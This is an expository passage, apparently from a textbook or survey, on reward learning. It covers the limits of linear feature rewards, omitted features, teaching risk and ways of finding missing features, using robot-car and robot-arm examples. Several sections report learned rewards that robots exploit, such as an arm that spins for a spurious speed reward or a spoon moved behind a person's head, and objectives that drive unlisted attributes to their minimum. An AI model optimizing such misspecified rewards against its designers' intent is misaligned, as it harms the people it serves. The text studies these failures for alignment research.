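A learner usually can't be sure what its actions will lead to, so it also has to rank gambles. Suppose one policy gives the car an even chance of (0.8, 0.1) or (0.2, 0.5), and another gives it an even chance of (0.8, 0.5) or (0.2, 0.1). Each level of closeness and each level of deviation is equally likely under both policies, which differ only in how they combine the levels.

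Attributes are additively independent if the person is always indifferent between such gambles. The car's teacher is indifferent between the two policies, since both are worth −1.8 on average. A teacher who can tolerate one problem on a trip but not both at once would prefer the first policy. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, showed that additive independence makes utility a sum over the attributes, and remarked that most procedures for rating people and products rely on it, often implicitly. Apprenticeship learning relies on it too, because a learner that matches feature expectations can't distinguish the two policies, which both have expectations of (0.5, 0.3).

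A weighted sum of features can rank sure outcomes correctly but fail to express preferences between gambles. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives the example of a person whose utility is 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy, and 0 for being neither. A sum with 2 points for health and 1 for wealth ranks these four outcomes correctly. The person's expected utility is 2 if all four are equally likely and 2.5 if there is an even chance of being both or neither, so they prefer the second gamble. But the chances of health and of wealth are each one half in both gambles, so any weighted sum gives the two gambles the same expected score.

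Adding a product term fixes this. If h and w are 1 when the person is healthy and wealthy and 0 otherwise, the utility is 2h + w + 2hw. The positive coefficient on hw makes health and wealth complements, so each is worth more with the other. A negative coefficient would make them substitutes. Keeney proves that if a person's preferences among gambles on either of two attributes don't depend on the level of the other, a sum can express their utility, with a product term if needed.

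More attributes can require many more products, and ten can need up to 1,023 coefficients, one for every possible group of attributes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that Keeney and Raiffa, in their textbook, suggest using only the plain sum or a restricted multiplicative form when there are four or more attributes. Keeney accepts that the result may still be a good approximation when the conditions don't hold exactly.

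### Speed on an empty road and near people

Suppose a teacher wants the car to drive fast on an empty road but slowly near people. The designer has chosen two features, speed (1 for fast, 0 for slow) and people (1 if anyone is nearby).

| Situation | Fast | Slow | Fast minus slow | Teacher prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Fast |
| People nearby | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Slow |

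The car's speed doesn't change whether people are there, so the feature difference is the same in both rows and the weight on people has no effect on either choice. The weight on speed would have to be positive in the first row and negative in the second.

The designer can solve this by adding the product of the two features as a third feature, which is 1 only when the car drives fast near people. The feature difference between driving fast and driving slowly is then (1, 0, 0) on the empty road and (1, 0, 1) near people. With weights of (1, 0, −3), driving fast earns 1 more than driving slowly on the empty road and 2 less near people.

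Without the product feature, corrections can make the learner worse than a fixed rule. Suppose the two situations alternate, starting with the empty road, and the preference perceptron starts with a weight of 0.5 on speed. It gets the first round right. Near people it drives fast, and the correction lowers the weight to −0.5. It then drives slowly on the empty road, and the next correction raises the weight back to 0.5. From the second round on, every choice is wrong, and the car loses 3 every two rounds, while a car that always drove slowly would lose 1. With the product feature, the perceptron makes no more mistakes after two corrections.

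Researchers have tested a similar preference on a simulated highway, where a car should go as fast as possible but no more than twice the speed of traffic when police are within two car lengths. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) used a person's demonstrations of a policy of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) reported that two nonlinear methods did better than linear ones on this task. The task was built around an interaction between speed and police, so it shows what happens when a weighted sum fails, but not how often people's preferences make it fail.

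### A test for any set of choices

In the speed example, two choices contradicted each other directly. Contradictions can also be spread over more choices. For each choice i, let dᵢ be the features of the action the teacher chose minus those of the action the teacher rejected. If the teacher makes no mistakes and strictly prefers each chosen action, some weights fit all the choices (wᵀdᵢ > 0 for every i) exactly when no numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, other than all zeros, give

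Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0.

If weights w fit every choice, then wᵀ(Σ λᵢdᵢ) is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, with at least one positive, so Σ λᵢdᵢ can't be zero. Conversely, if no weighted average of the feature differences is zero, the average closest to zero is a set of weights that fits every choice.

In the speed example, the feature differences are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which add up to zero. With the product feature, they become (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, −1), and no weighted sum of them is zero unless both weights are zero.

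In the car example, three of the teacher's choices can conflict even though no two of them do. Choosing the usual path over the path past the doors gives (−0.6, 0.4), and choosing it over the detour gives (0.1, −0.4). Suppose the teacher later picks a path that is 0.5 closer to the doors, with the same deviation, because it has a charger. This choice gives (0.5, 0), and the three differences add up to zero. With k features, any set of conflicting choices contains a group of at most k + 1 that conflict, and a linear program can search for a conflict.

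Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few choices. If there are at least as many features as choices, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, every possible set of answers passes.

A designer's choice of questions can also hide the fact that a teacher's preferences aren't linear. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, create pairs of hypothetical outcomes and ask the teacher which is better. Each question splits the remaining set of possible weights, so either answer leaves some weights that fit. Shi and Knox present this consistency as a benefit, but it means the answers would look linear even if the preferences weren't. For example, after asking about speed on an empty road, the method wouldn't ask about the same feature difference near people, because that question wouldn't split the remaining weights. To test for linearity,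 the designer has to repeat questions with the same feature difference in different circumstances.

### Why noise blurs the test

A contradiction may just be a teacher's mistake. If a teacher prefers speed everywhere but makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, the pattern in the speed example (fast on the empty road, slow near people) appears in 9 percent of such pairs of choices.

Repeating the questions helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the teacher faces each situation 20 times and chooses fast 18 times on the empty road and twice near people. Under the noisy-choice model, a linear reward without the product must predict the same probability of choosing fast in both situations. The best fit is 50 percent, with a weight of zero on speed. The learner would conclude that the teacher doesn't care about speed and chooses at random, although the teacher cares a lot. With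 the product, the model can predict 90 and 10 percent, which makes these 40 choices more than two million times as likely. After a single choice in each situation, the advantage would be much too small to distinguish the explanations.

### Can rich enough features remove the restriction?

Abbeel and Ng reply that linearity restricts very little if the features are rich enough. In the extreme case, each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. Each weight is then the reward for one pair, so the weights can represent any reward function. The speed example would have four features, with weights of 1 for fast on an empty road, −2 for fast near people, and 0 for the other two.

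This is correct, but the learner can no longer generalize. If each of 1,000 streets has its own features, a correction on one street doesn't change the weights for any other. A learner that guesses between fast and slow on each new street will make about 500 mistakes. It needed two corrections when the features were speed, people, and the product of the two.

The table also raises the number of demonstrations needed for a guarantee. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, about 400 trajectories were enough to estimate the 64 region features to within 0.05. A table would need 65,536 features, one for each of four actions in each of 16,384 cells. It repeats each region's weight in 1,024 entries, which makes the weight vector's Euclidean norm 32 times as large. The estimate then has to be 32 times as accurate for the same guarantee on value. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number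 of trajectories, the guarantee requires 1,024 times as many, or about 410,000, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Designers can also choose a feature set between a few raw attributes and a full table. The 22 route features from the taxi study give a manageable 231 products of two features, but over four million products if any number can be multiplied. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with polynomial terms and then selects among them. Such terms can help because a learner that matches both average speed and average squared speed also matches how much the speed varies. With average speed alone, driving at a constant 50 kilometers per hour looks the same as spending half the time at 0 and half at 100.

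In a robot-arm experiment in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), no weighted sum of features equaled the true reward when the features gave only the position of the arm's tip, and only a nonlinear method learned it. A finer grid of features could express the reward as a weighted sum, but one of the rival methods still failed to generalize meaningfully. Nonlinear rewards can also be hard to learn. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that they can take any shape, so the learner may have to search over a very large number of parameters.

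The features don't have to express the true reward exactly. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the weighted sum's largest error in any state. If that error is at most e, it adds at most 2e/(1−γ) to the gap between teacher and learner. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2. In the speed example without the product, the best sum is off by 0.75 in every case, so the limit is 15. This guarantee is of little use, because the car could lose at most 20 even by driving fast near people forever.

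### Units and thresholds

Changing a feature's unit doesn't affect which preferences a weighted sum can express, because the weight can change to compensate. But it can greatly affect learning. Suppose the designer measures the car's deviation in units a tenth as large, which multiplies every deviation value by ten. The learner's old weights, (−1, −2), become (−1, −0.2), and it makes the same choices as before. The first correction now has a feature difference of (−0.6, 4) and changes the weights to (−1.6, 3.8). The learner then rewards deviation and takes the detour, whereas the same correction in the original units led it to the teacher's path.

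*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) divides each driving feature by its largest value in the data, so that speeds, accelerations and distances all lie between 0 and 1. This makes the designer's choice of units irrelevant, but the scale then depends on the most extreme value, so one very hard stop shrinks the scaled values of all other braking.

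Dividing a feature by a constant keeps the reward linear in that feature, but many preferences are nonlinear. Keeney considers a project that will kill half the fish in a stream, and another with an even chance of killing all or none. He writes that most people would prefer the certain loss, although the average loss is the same. A weighted sum can't express this preference if its only feature is the share of fish killed. Adding the square of that share as a second feature solves the problem, because the average square is 0.25 for the certain loss and 0.5 for the gamble.

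A teacher may want a car to stay at least a meter away from people and not care about any distance beyond that. If the feature is distance, a weighted sum can't express this threshold, because the second meter adds as much reward as the first. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator avoided this problem by dividing the distance to the nearest car into ten steps, each with its own feature, so a collision could have a large penalty without affecting the value of longer distances. The learner then has ten weights to learn instead of one, and it still can't represent a threshold inside a step.

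### Priorities that no finite weight can express

Some teachers say that one thing always comes first, as avoiding collisions did in Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driving style. Taken literally, this means no lane is worth any extra risk of collision. If a collision has weight −W and a better lane is worth g, a linear learner will accept any extra risk below g/W. A larger W lowers this limit but never brings it to zero.

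Adding features doesn't help, because no single number can represent a strict priority between risk and lane quality when both vary continuously. Such preferences violate what Abdellaoui and Gonzales call the Archimedean axiom, under which enough equal steps in one attribute outweigh any fixed difference in another. The test for linear fit can't detect the violation, because a large enough W fits any finite number of choices.

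A finite weight W on risk is enough if differences in risk can't be arbitrarily small. If a better lane is worth at most 1 and the smallest possible difference in risk is one in a million, any W above a million keeps risk the priority. But if Abbeel and Ng's learner scales the weights to add up to at most 1, the better lane is worth less than a millionth per step. With γ = 0.99, choosing the right lanes forever is worth less than 0.0001 in total, so a learner that matches the teacher to within 0.01 may ignore lanes.

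The weights their algorithm learned for the nice style were far less strict. Each time step, a tenth of a second, lowered the reward by 0.077 if the car was in a collision and added 0.024 more in the right lane than in the middle lane. By these weights alone, about a third of a second in the right lane instead of the middle one offsets a tenth of a second in a collision. The learned policy still almost never collided, probably because the simulated car rarely had to choose between avoiding a collision and staying in the right lane. A designer who wants avoiding collisions to always come first can have the learner compare collision risk first and use the weighted sum only to break ties.

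## What happens when the designer leaves out a feature that matters?

Even when the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer may leave one out. Suppose the robot car's teacher also dislikes wet floors, because the car skids on them, but the designer never thought of water. Wetness is then an omitted feature, meaning that the teacher cares about it but the learner's feature map doesn't include it. If we measure wetness as the share of a path that is wet and give it a true weight of −5, the teacher's weights on closeness to doors, deviation and wetness are (−3, −1, −5). The learner has only the first two features.

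The latent loss now has a visible part and a hidden part:

w∗ᵀ(φ(s,a∗) − φ(s,a)) = w_Vᵀ(φ_V(s,a∗) − φ_V(s,a)) + w_Hᵀ(φ_H(s,a∗) − φ_H(s,a)).

The difference in reward between the teacher's best action and an alternative is V + H, where V comes from the listed features and H from the omitted ones. The sum can't be negative, but either part can be, so the best action may look like a mistake to a learner that has only the listed features.

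### Corrections that teach nothing

Suppose two paths both have the listed features (0.2, 0.5), but 60 percent of one path is wet and the other is dry. The car scores them equally and takes the wet one. The latent loss is 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, all of it from wetness, which is not a listed feature. The teacher points to the dry path, and the car adds the difference in listed features to its weights. That difference is (0, 0), so the weights stay the same. If the car always breaks the tie the same way, it loses 3.0 every time, and its regret after a hundred corrections is 300.

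People rarely correct a robot over a difference they don't care about, so a correction between two options with identical features still gives the designer strong evidence that the feature list is incomplete. A learner that only updates weights discards this evidence.

### Corrections that teach the wrong thing

More often, avoiding the water also changes a listed feature. In a corridor with a wet patch, for example, the car can drive straight through the patch or swerve around it.

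| Path | Closeness to doors | Deviation from route | Share that is wet | Value by w∗ | Value without wetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.7 | −0.7 |
| Swerve | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

Driving straight has a latent loss of 1.4. The hidden part is 2.0 and the visible part is −0.6, because swerving adds deviation.

Suppose the car starts with the correct weights on both listed features, (−3, −1). It drives straight, and the teacher corrects it. The visible difference is (0, 0.6), so the preference perceptron changes the weights to (−3, −0.4). The car drives straight again, and a second correction changes them to (−3, 0.2). The car now swerves around the water, but only because its weight on deviation is positive. It will also swerve on dry floors, losing 0.6 reward each time.

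If the teacher corrects that as well, the weights go back to (−3, −0.4) and the car drives through the next wet patch. When wet and dry corridors alternate, the corrections keep undoing each other, as they did with speed near people. Products of listed features fixed the earlier problem, but they can't help here because no listed feature indicates whether the floor is wet.

The mistake is harder to notice when the omitted feature varies with a listed one. Suppose that on rainy days people carry water in through the doors, so the wet share of a path is always 0.4 times its closeness to doors. A door weight of −5 then reproduces the teacher's preferences exactly, since −3 − 5 × 0.4 = −5. The learner makes no errors on rainy days, but on a dry day it chooses a path with features (0.1, 0.9) over one with (0.3, 0.1), although the teacher prefers the second by 0.2. Statisticians call this omitted-variable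 bias.

The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey include a random term for factors the researcher can't see, but this only works if those factors are unrelated to the listed features. That condition fails in the corridor, where wetness is related to deviation because the straight path is the wet one.

### How large can the hidden loss be?

Abbeel and Ng's bound for imperfect features also covers omitted features, because it treats any reward the features don't capture as an error. Here that error lies between −5 and 0 per step, so with γ = 0.9 it can add at most 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the gap between teacher and learner. It adds the full 50 if the teacher always stays dry and the learner always drives through water. The bound depends only on the largest error, so it is the same for a building with a single puddle as for a flooded one.

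Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, looked more closely at what the learner can't see. They describe the learner's view by a matrix A, so that it sees Aφ(s) where the teacher sees φ(s). In the simplest case, A just deletes some features. They scale the true weights to length 1 and define the teaching risk as

ρ = max w∗ᵀv, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

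Each v is a feature change that the learner can't detect, and ρ is the most such a change can be worth to the teacher. When A deletes features, ρ is the length of the vector of deleted weights divided by the length of the full weight vector. For the car, this is 5/√35, or about 0.85. If the designer had listed wetness and forgotten deviation, ρ would have been only about 0.17.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, as far as it can see. Haug and colleagues prove that the gap in true value is then less than

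ε/σ(A) + ρ × (the greatest distance between two policies' feature expectations).

σ(A) measures how much A shrinks the differences the learner can observe, and it is 1 if A only deletes features. As ε goes to zero, the first term vanishes but the second stays, so better imitation can't remove the hidden loss. For one-path trips with all three features between 0 and 1, the second term is 0.85 × √3, or about 8.7 on the teacher's original scale. The true maximum on that scale is 5, because two policies that match on the listed features can differ only in wetness.

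The teaching risk also depends on units. If we measured wetness in percent, its weight would be −0.05 and ρ would fall to about 0.016, although the car would skid just as often. The distance between policies would grow to compensate, so only the product of the risk and the distance is informative.

Haug and colleagues tested the measure on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features. They gave learners random views of between 1 and 100 dimensions and had them imitate an optimal teacher with Abbeel and Ng's projection method. Performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower. But many learners did well even with fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues describe their bound as overly conservative in general. High risk did less harm when later rewards counted for more, because the learner then only had to find some good region eventually rather than the nearest one quickly.

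A designer who has forgotten about water can't calculate the teaching risk, because the formula requires the true weights and the missing features. The teaching risk is more useful to a teacher who knows which features the learner can't see.

### The best behavior may be a bad lesson

When a learner can't observe every feature that affects reward, its teacher may do better by not demonstrating the best behavior. Haug and colleagues give the example of five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right and moves back and forth between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step on average. The learner sees only that the teacher stays away from the middle. Doing the same at the left end would fit that observation equally well but earn −0.75 per step on average.

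If the teacher instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns only 0.25. The learner may again pick the mirror image, but that earns −0.25, so the worst outcome is much less bad.

They also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. For mixtures of finitely many policies, the set has corners, and the result can fail. For example, if the path past the doors is also the wet one, the teacher's usual path is best with or without the wetness feature.

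Other theoretical work avoids this problem through its assumptions. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a teacher who picks demonstrations to suit the learner can bring the learner's value within ε of the teacher's, but only if some weights on the learner's own features already give a value within ε/2 of the teacher's. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for a teacher whose policy the learner can't reproduce, but still assumes that the true reward is among those the learner considers.

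### When optimizing an incomplete list makes things worse

In the corridor, the damage came from inferring the wrong weights. An incomplete list can also do harm when the weights on it are right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The model makes three main assumptions:

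- The person always wants more of every attribute, and the robot's objective always rewards more of every listed one.
- Raising any attribute uses up a limited resource, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it approaches the highest feasible value.

If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a listed one.

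The person may still gain more than they lose. By the main theorem, they must end up worse off if going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Their utility will then end up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without this condition, some incomplete objectives avoid that outcome.

In one example, the designers of a recommender system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. As revenue and engagement rise together, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then drops to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement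 reach 7.07 and the other two fall to zero.

A weighted sum can satisfy the theorem's condition, but only if the resource limit is curved, as it is here, where each extra point of revenue uses more of the budget than the last. If the utility and the limit are both linear, a given trade is either always worth making or never worth making. The harm in this example is also limited, because squared values use up the budget even when they are negative, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

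### Remedies, and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. Any gain on the listed attributes is then a real gain. But if diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, revenue and engagement are already as high as the budget allows, so the recommender can't improve anything.

Another remedy is to let the person revise the list. It should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility gained per unit of the resource. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' list is good. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system. The guarantee assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. A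 wasteful robot could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe response to that possibility is to switch the robot off immediately.

Combining the two remedies works best. The person lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other while holding the rest fixed. In the example, trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5. Trading well-being for engagement then brings those two to 5 as well, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state if utility has diminishing or constant returns and each further gain in an attribute uses at least as much of the limited resource as the last.

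These remedies still require a person or system to keep track of what the list leaves out. The recommender's designers knew about community well-being and omitted it because it was hard to measure. The car's designer never thought of water, so wouldn't know to put it on the list or to tell the car to leave it alone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares incomplete rewards to economic contracts, which also can't cover every situation, and argues that the incompleteness is a fundamental problem and not just the result of poor engineering.

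### Can a robot tell that something is missing?

In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot learns to keep the arm near the table. Bobu and colleagues noticed that this would be a strange way to lower the arm, since someone who wanted it lower would push it straight down.

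Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this into an estimate of how well the listed features explain a push u:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u_min‖²)).

Here u_min is the weakest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight of the effort penalty. Suppose only downward force changes the height. A push of 4 units sideways and 1 down has a squared strength of 17, but a push of 1 straight down, with a squared strength of 1, would have changed the height just as much, so the difference is 16. A push of 4 down and 1 sideways also has a squared strength of 17, but the weakest equivalent push is 4 straight down, with a squared strength of 16. The difference is then 1, and β̂ is 16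 times as high as for the first push.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that a listed feature explains the push, then multiplies the weight change in Bajcsy and colleagues' update by p. If p is 0, the push doesn't change the weights.

To calibrate p, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Each correction concerned the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The researchers then calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person meant to correct. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features on the list, so learning from every push would have taught the robot something false.

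Another 12 people tested the method while the robot was learning. They corrected a cup that was too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature. The study measured error as the difference between the features of the robot's movement and those of the correct movement. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower error than the ordinary update, and its weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, the methods did equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find that the robot completed the task or understood them better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

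### Where detection fails

This test would probably miss the problem with the car's swerve. Pushing the car sideways to avoid water is also the most efficient way to increase its deviation, so β̂ would be high and the car would make a full update toward the wrong reward. The test works only when the person's input looks like an inefficient way to change the listed features.

Bobu and colleagues found the same weakness with demonstrations. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table, while the robot's features covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot estimated the feature weights together with β, the demonstrator's reliability, and treated a low β for every set of weights as a sign that a feature was missing.

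| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from a different starting point | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

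In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. In the last case, the feature was on the list, but people didn't optimize it as the robot expected. Lowering the cup to table height immediately scored best, but most people lowered it gradually. So low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the model of human behavior is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the two. They add that longer feature lists make detection harder, since some combination of weights will usually fit any single demonstration.

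This limit remains in work from 2026. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each recorded trajectory a hidden factor that stands for whatever the record leaves out, and uses it to measure how much missing information may have influenced the teacher. For the car, the factor could separate wet trips from dry ones, but it wouldn't identify water as the cause. The method also doesn't try to reconstruct the missing observations.

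*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that demonstrations leave unclear. A feature the teacher cares about should vary little between demonstrations, so the robot asks for new demonstrations about features that vary widely. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random questions. But the robot can only ask about features it has. The car's teacher deviates a lot on wet days and little on dry ones, so the car might ask about deviation and never about water. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), also assumes that the robot starts with a set of candidate features.

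### Does it help to list everything?

A designer worried about omissions could list every feature they can think of. Irrelevant features do little harm if the data can show that their weights should be zero. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) added features with a true weight of zero to a simulated control task. The average score was −131.8 with two extra features and −130.9 with five. The difference was well within the variation between runs, and both scores beat the baseline.

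The study also fixed the weights of the three features that varied least in the data at 1, 1 and 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. This barely worsened the score, which was −129.9. Large errors in a weight are harmless when the feature hardly varies, but the same weights could do badly in a task where it varies more.

Extra features are more dangerous when they correlate with something that matters. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two simulated robot movements was better, using 52,326 comparisons labeled according to a known, true reward. They then trained some robots to maximize the learned reward and others to maximize the true reward.

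| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Good movements in the data were slightly faster on average, so the network had learned a small reward for speed. A small false weight matters little while the feature stays within its usual range. In a linear reward, a false weight of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 if the feature lies between 0 and 1, but it adds 10 if the robot drives the feature to 100. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved performance in this task.

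That didn't fix the feeding task, where the false correlation involved a relevant feature. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed distance to the mouth instead of its absolute value. The robot could then score higher by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues also hid a relevant feature, the food, from the learner. With everything visible, the feeding robot succeeded in 97.3 percent of trials. When the learner couldn't see the food, success fell to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0 percent of trials without seeing the food, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

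These networks were not linear in their inputs, and programs supplied all the preferences, so the percentages don't apply to a linear learner taught by people. But the study shows that high accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize. With noisy preferences, some networks that were 99.5 percent accurate on validation data led to worse behavior than others at 98.5 percent.

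More data of the same kind can't separate two features that always occur together. In a 2026 test by Ngui and colleagues, the relevant feature depended on a laptop, but people's corrections of the robot were equally consistent with a feature that depended on the laptop's original location. None of the models learned from those corrections that the laptop mattered rather than its original location. When the training data included scenes in which the laptop had moved, one model learned a feature close to the true one. Similarly, the car's teacher could dry the wet patch and then let the car drive straight, but this would help only a car that can sense water.

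## How can missing features be found or learned?

A car with a water sensor will still ignore water if wetness isn't one of its reward features. A person who corrects the car's path usually knows why the new path is better, so the simplest remedy is to ask them.

### Asking the teacher why

*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) extends coactive learning by letting the system ask users why they prefer one option to another. In the paper's example, a system plans a trip to New York, and the user would rather visit the Museum of Modern Art than Central Park. When asked why, the user might say that they prefer indoor activities in winter. The system adds this as a feature with a weight of zero, then applies the preference perceptron's usual update to the longer list of features.

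Questions take effort to answer, so the system asks one only when no weights fit all the corrections so far. It checks this after each correction, using the earlier test for a linear reward.

Suppose two corrections at wet patches have taught the robot car to reward deviation with a weight of 0.2. The car now drives through alternating dry and wet corridors, and each row shows the weights after the teacher's correction.

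| Corridor | Car's path | Weight on deviation | Weight on wetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Swerves | −0.4 | Not on the list |
| Wet | Straight | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Dry | Swerves | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wet | Straight | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Dry | Swerves | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Wet | Swerves (correct) | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The correction in the first dry corridor contradicts the earlier ones, so the car asks why driving straight is better. Both paths are dry, so the teacher can only answer that the straight one deviates less, which is already on the list. At the next wet patch the car asks again, and this time the teacher mentions the water. After three more corrections, the car handles both kinds of corridor.

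Teso and colleagues extend the perceptron's regret bound to a growing list of features:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w∗‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ (ξₜ + ηₜ).

The new term, ηₜ, is the part of the improvement in round t that comes from features not yet on the list. If the car never asked, ηₜ would be 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 at every wet patch and 0 in every dry corridor, so its average would stay at 1.0. With α = 1 and no slack, the car's long-run average loss would also be 1.0, since it would lose 1.4 at each wet patch and 0.6 in each dry corridor. Once wetness is on the list, ηₜ is zero and the average loss falls toward zero.

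The rule for when to ask is guaranteed to work only if the teacher makes no mistakes. After one contradictory correction, it may be that no weights fit, however many features the system adds, and it could then ask after every correction. Teso and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. They also tried a rule that estimates whether a contradiction is due to noise, but it did no better.

The method was tested on simulated users with random weights. In one task, the user had preferences about which of 50 rectangles a point should lie in. The system started with two features and reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, by which time it had added about 30 more. An ordinary coactive learner with all 50 features took 11 rounds, and learners with a fixed set of 80 percent of the features or fewer never reached a median loss of zero.

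The other task was to plan trips between ten cities in the Italian region of Trentino, with features such as total cost and travel time. After about 50 rounds, the system had added only about 20 features but did as well as a learner with about 75, which was 60 percent of all the features.

These results show that a few well-chosen features can be more useful than many arbitrary ones. But the simulated users always knew which of their features explained an improvement, and usually named an important one. The method also assumes an interface that turns the user's reason into a formula. A real user might say that a route "feels unsafe", which the system may have no way to measure.

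### Listing what matters in advance

Coactive critiquing reveals missing features only after the system makes mistakes, whereas Shi and Knox want the designer to find them first. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters until the answers reach fundamental objectives. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to save time. The designer then chooses a measurable feature for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds, or peak acceleration as a sign of collisions.

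This can produce a long list with a lot of overlap, so Shi and Knox draw a graph of which measurements cause which others and look for the cheapest set that covers everything the designer needs. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all of its direct causes are covered.

In the car's case, suppose that water and speed cause skidding, which damages furniture. Measuring damage costs 5, skidding 3, and water and speed 1 each, so the designer can cover damage for 2 by measuring water and speed. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest set of features to measure is equivalent to finding the cheapest way to cut every path between two points in a network, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

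Even when a measurement is covered, a weighted sum of its causes may not be able to replace it. If the car skids only when it drives fast through water, the designer also has to add the product of water and speed as a feature, as with speed near people.

The last step fits the weights using the hypothetical comparisons described earlier. Each answer cuts the set of possible weights roughly in half, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Shi and Knox take this bound from existing work on optimization, and it holds only if every answer is correct.

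Shi and Knox ran no experiments or user studies. Asking why the car should stay away from doors might lead a designer to think about damage, then skidding, then water. Nobody has tested whether non-experts would think of all three, or whether they can answer the hypothetical questions reliably.

### Building features out of demonstrations

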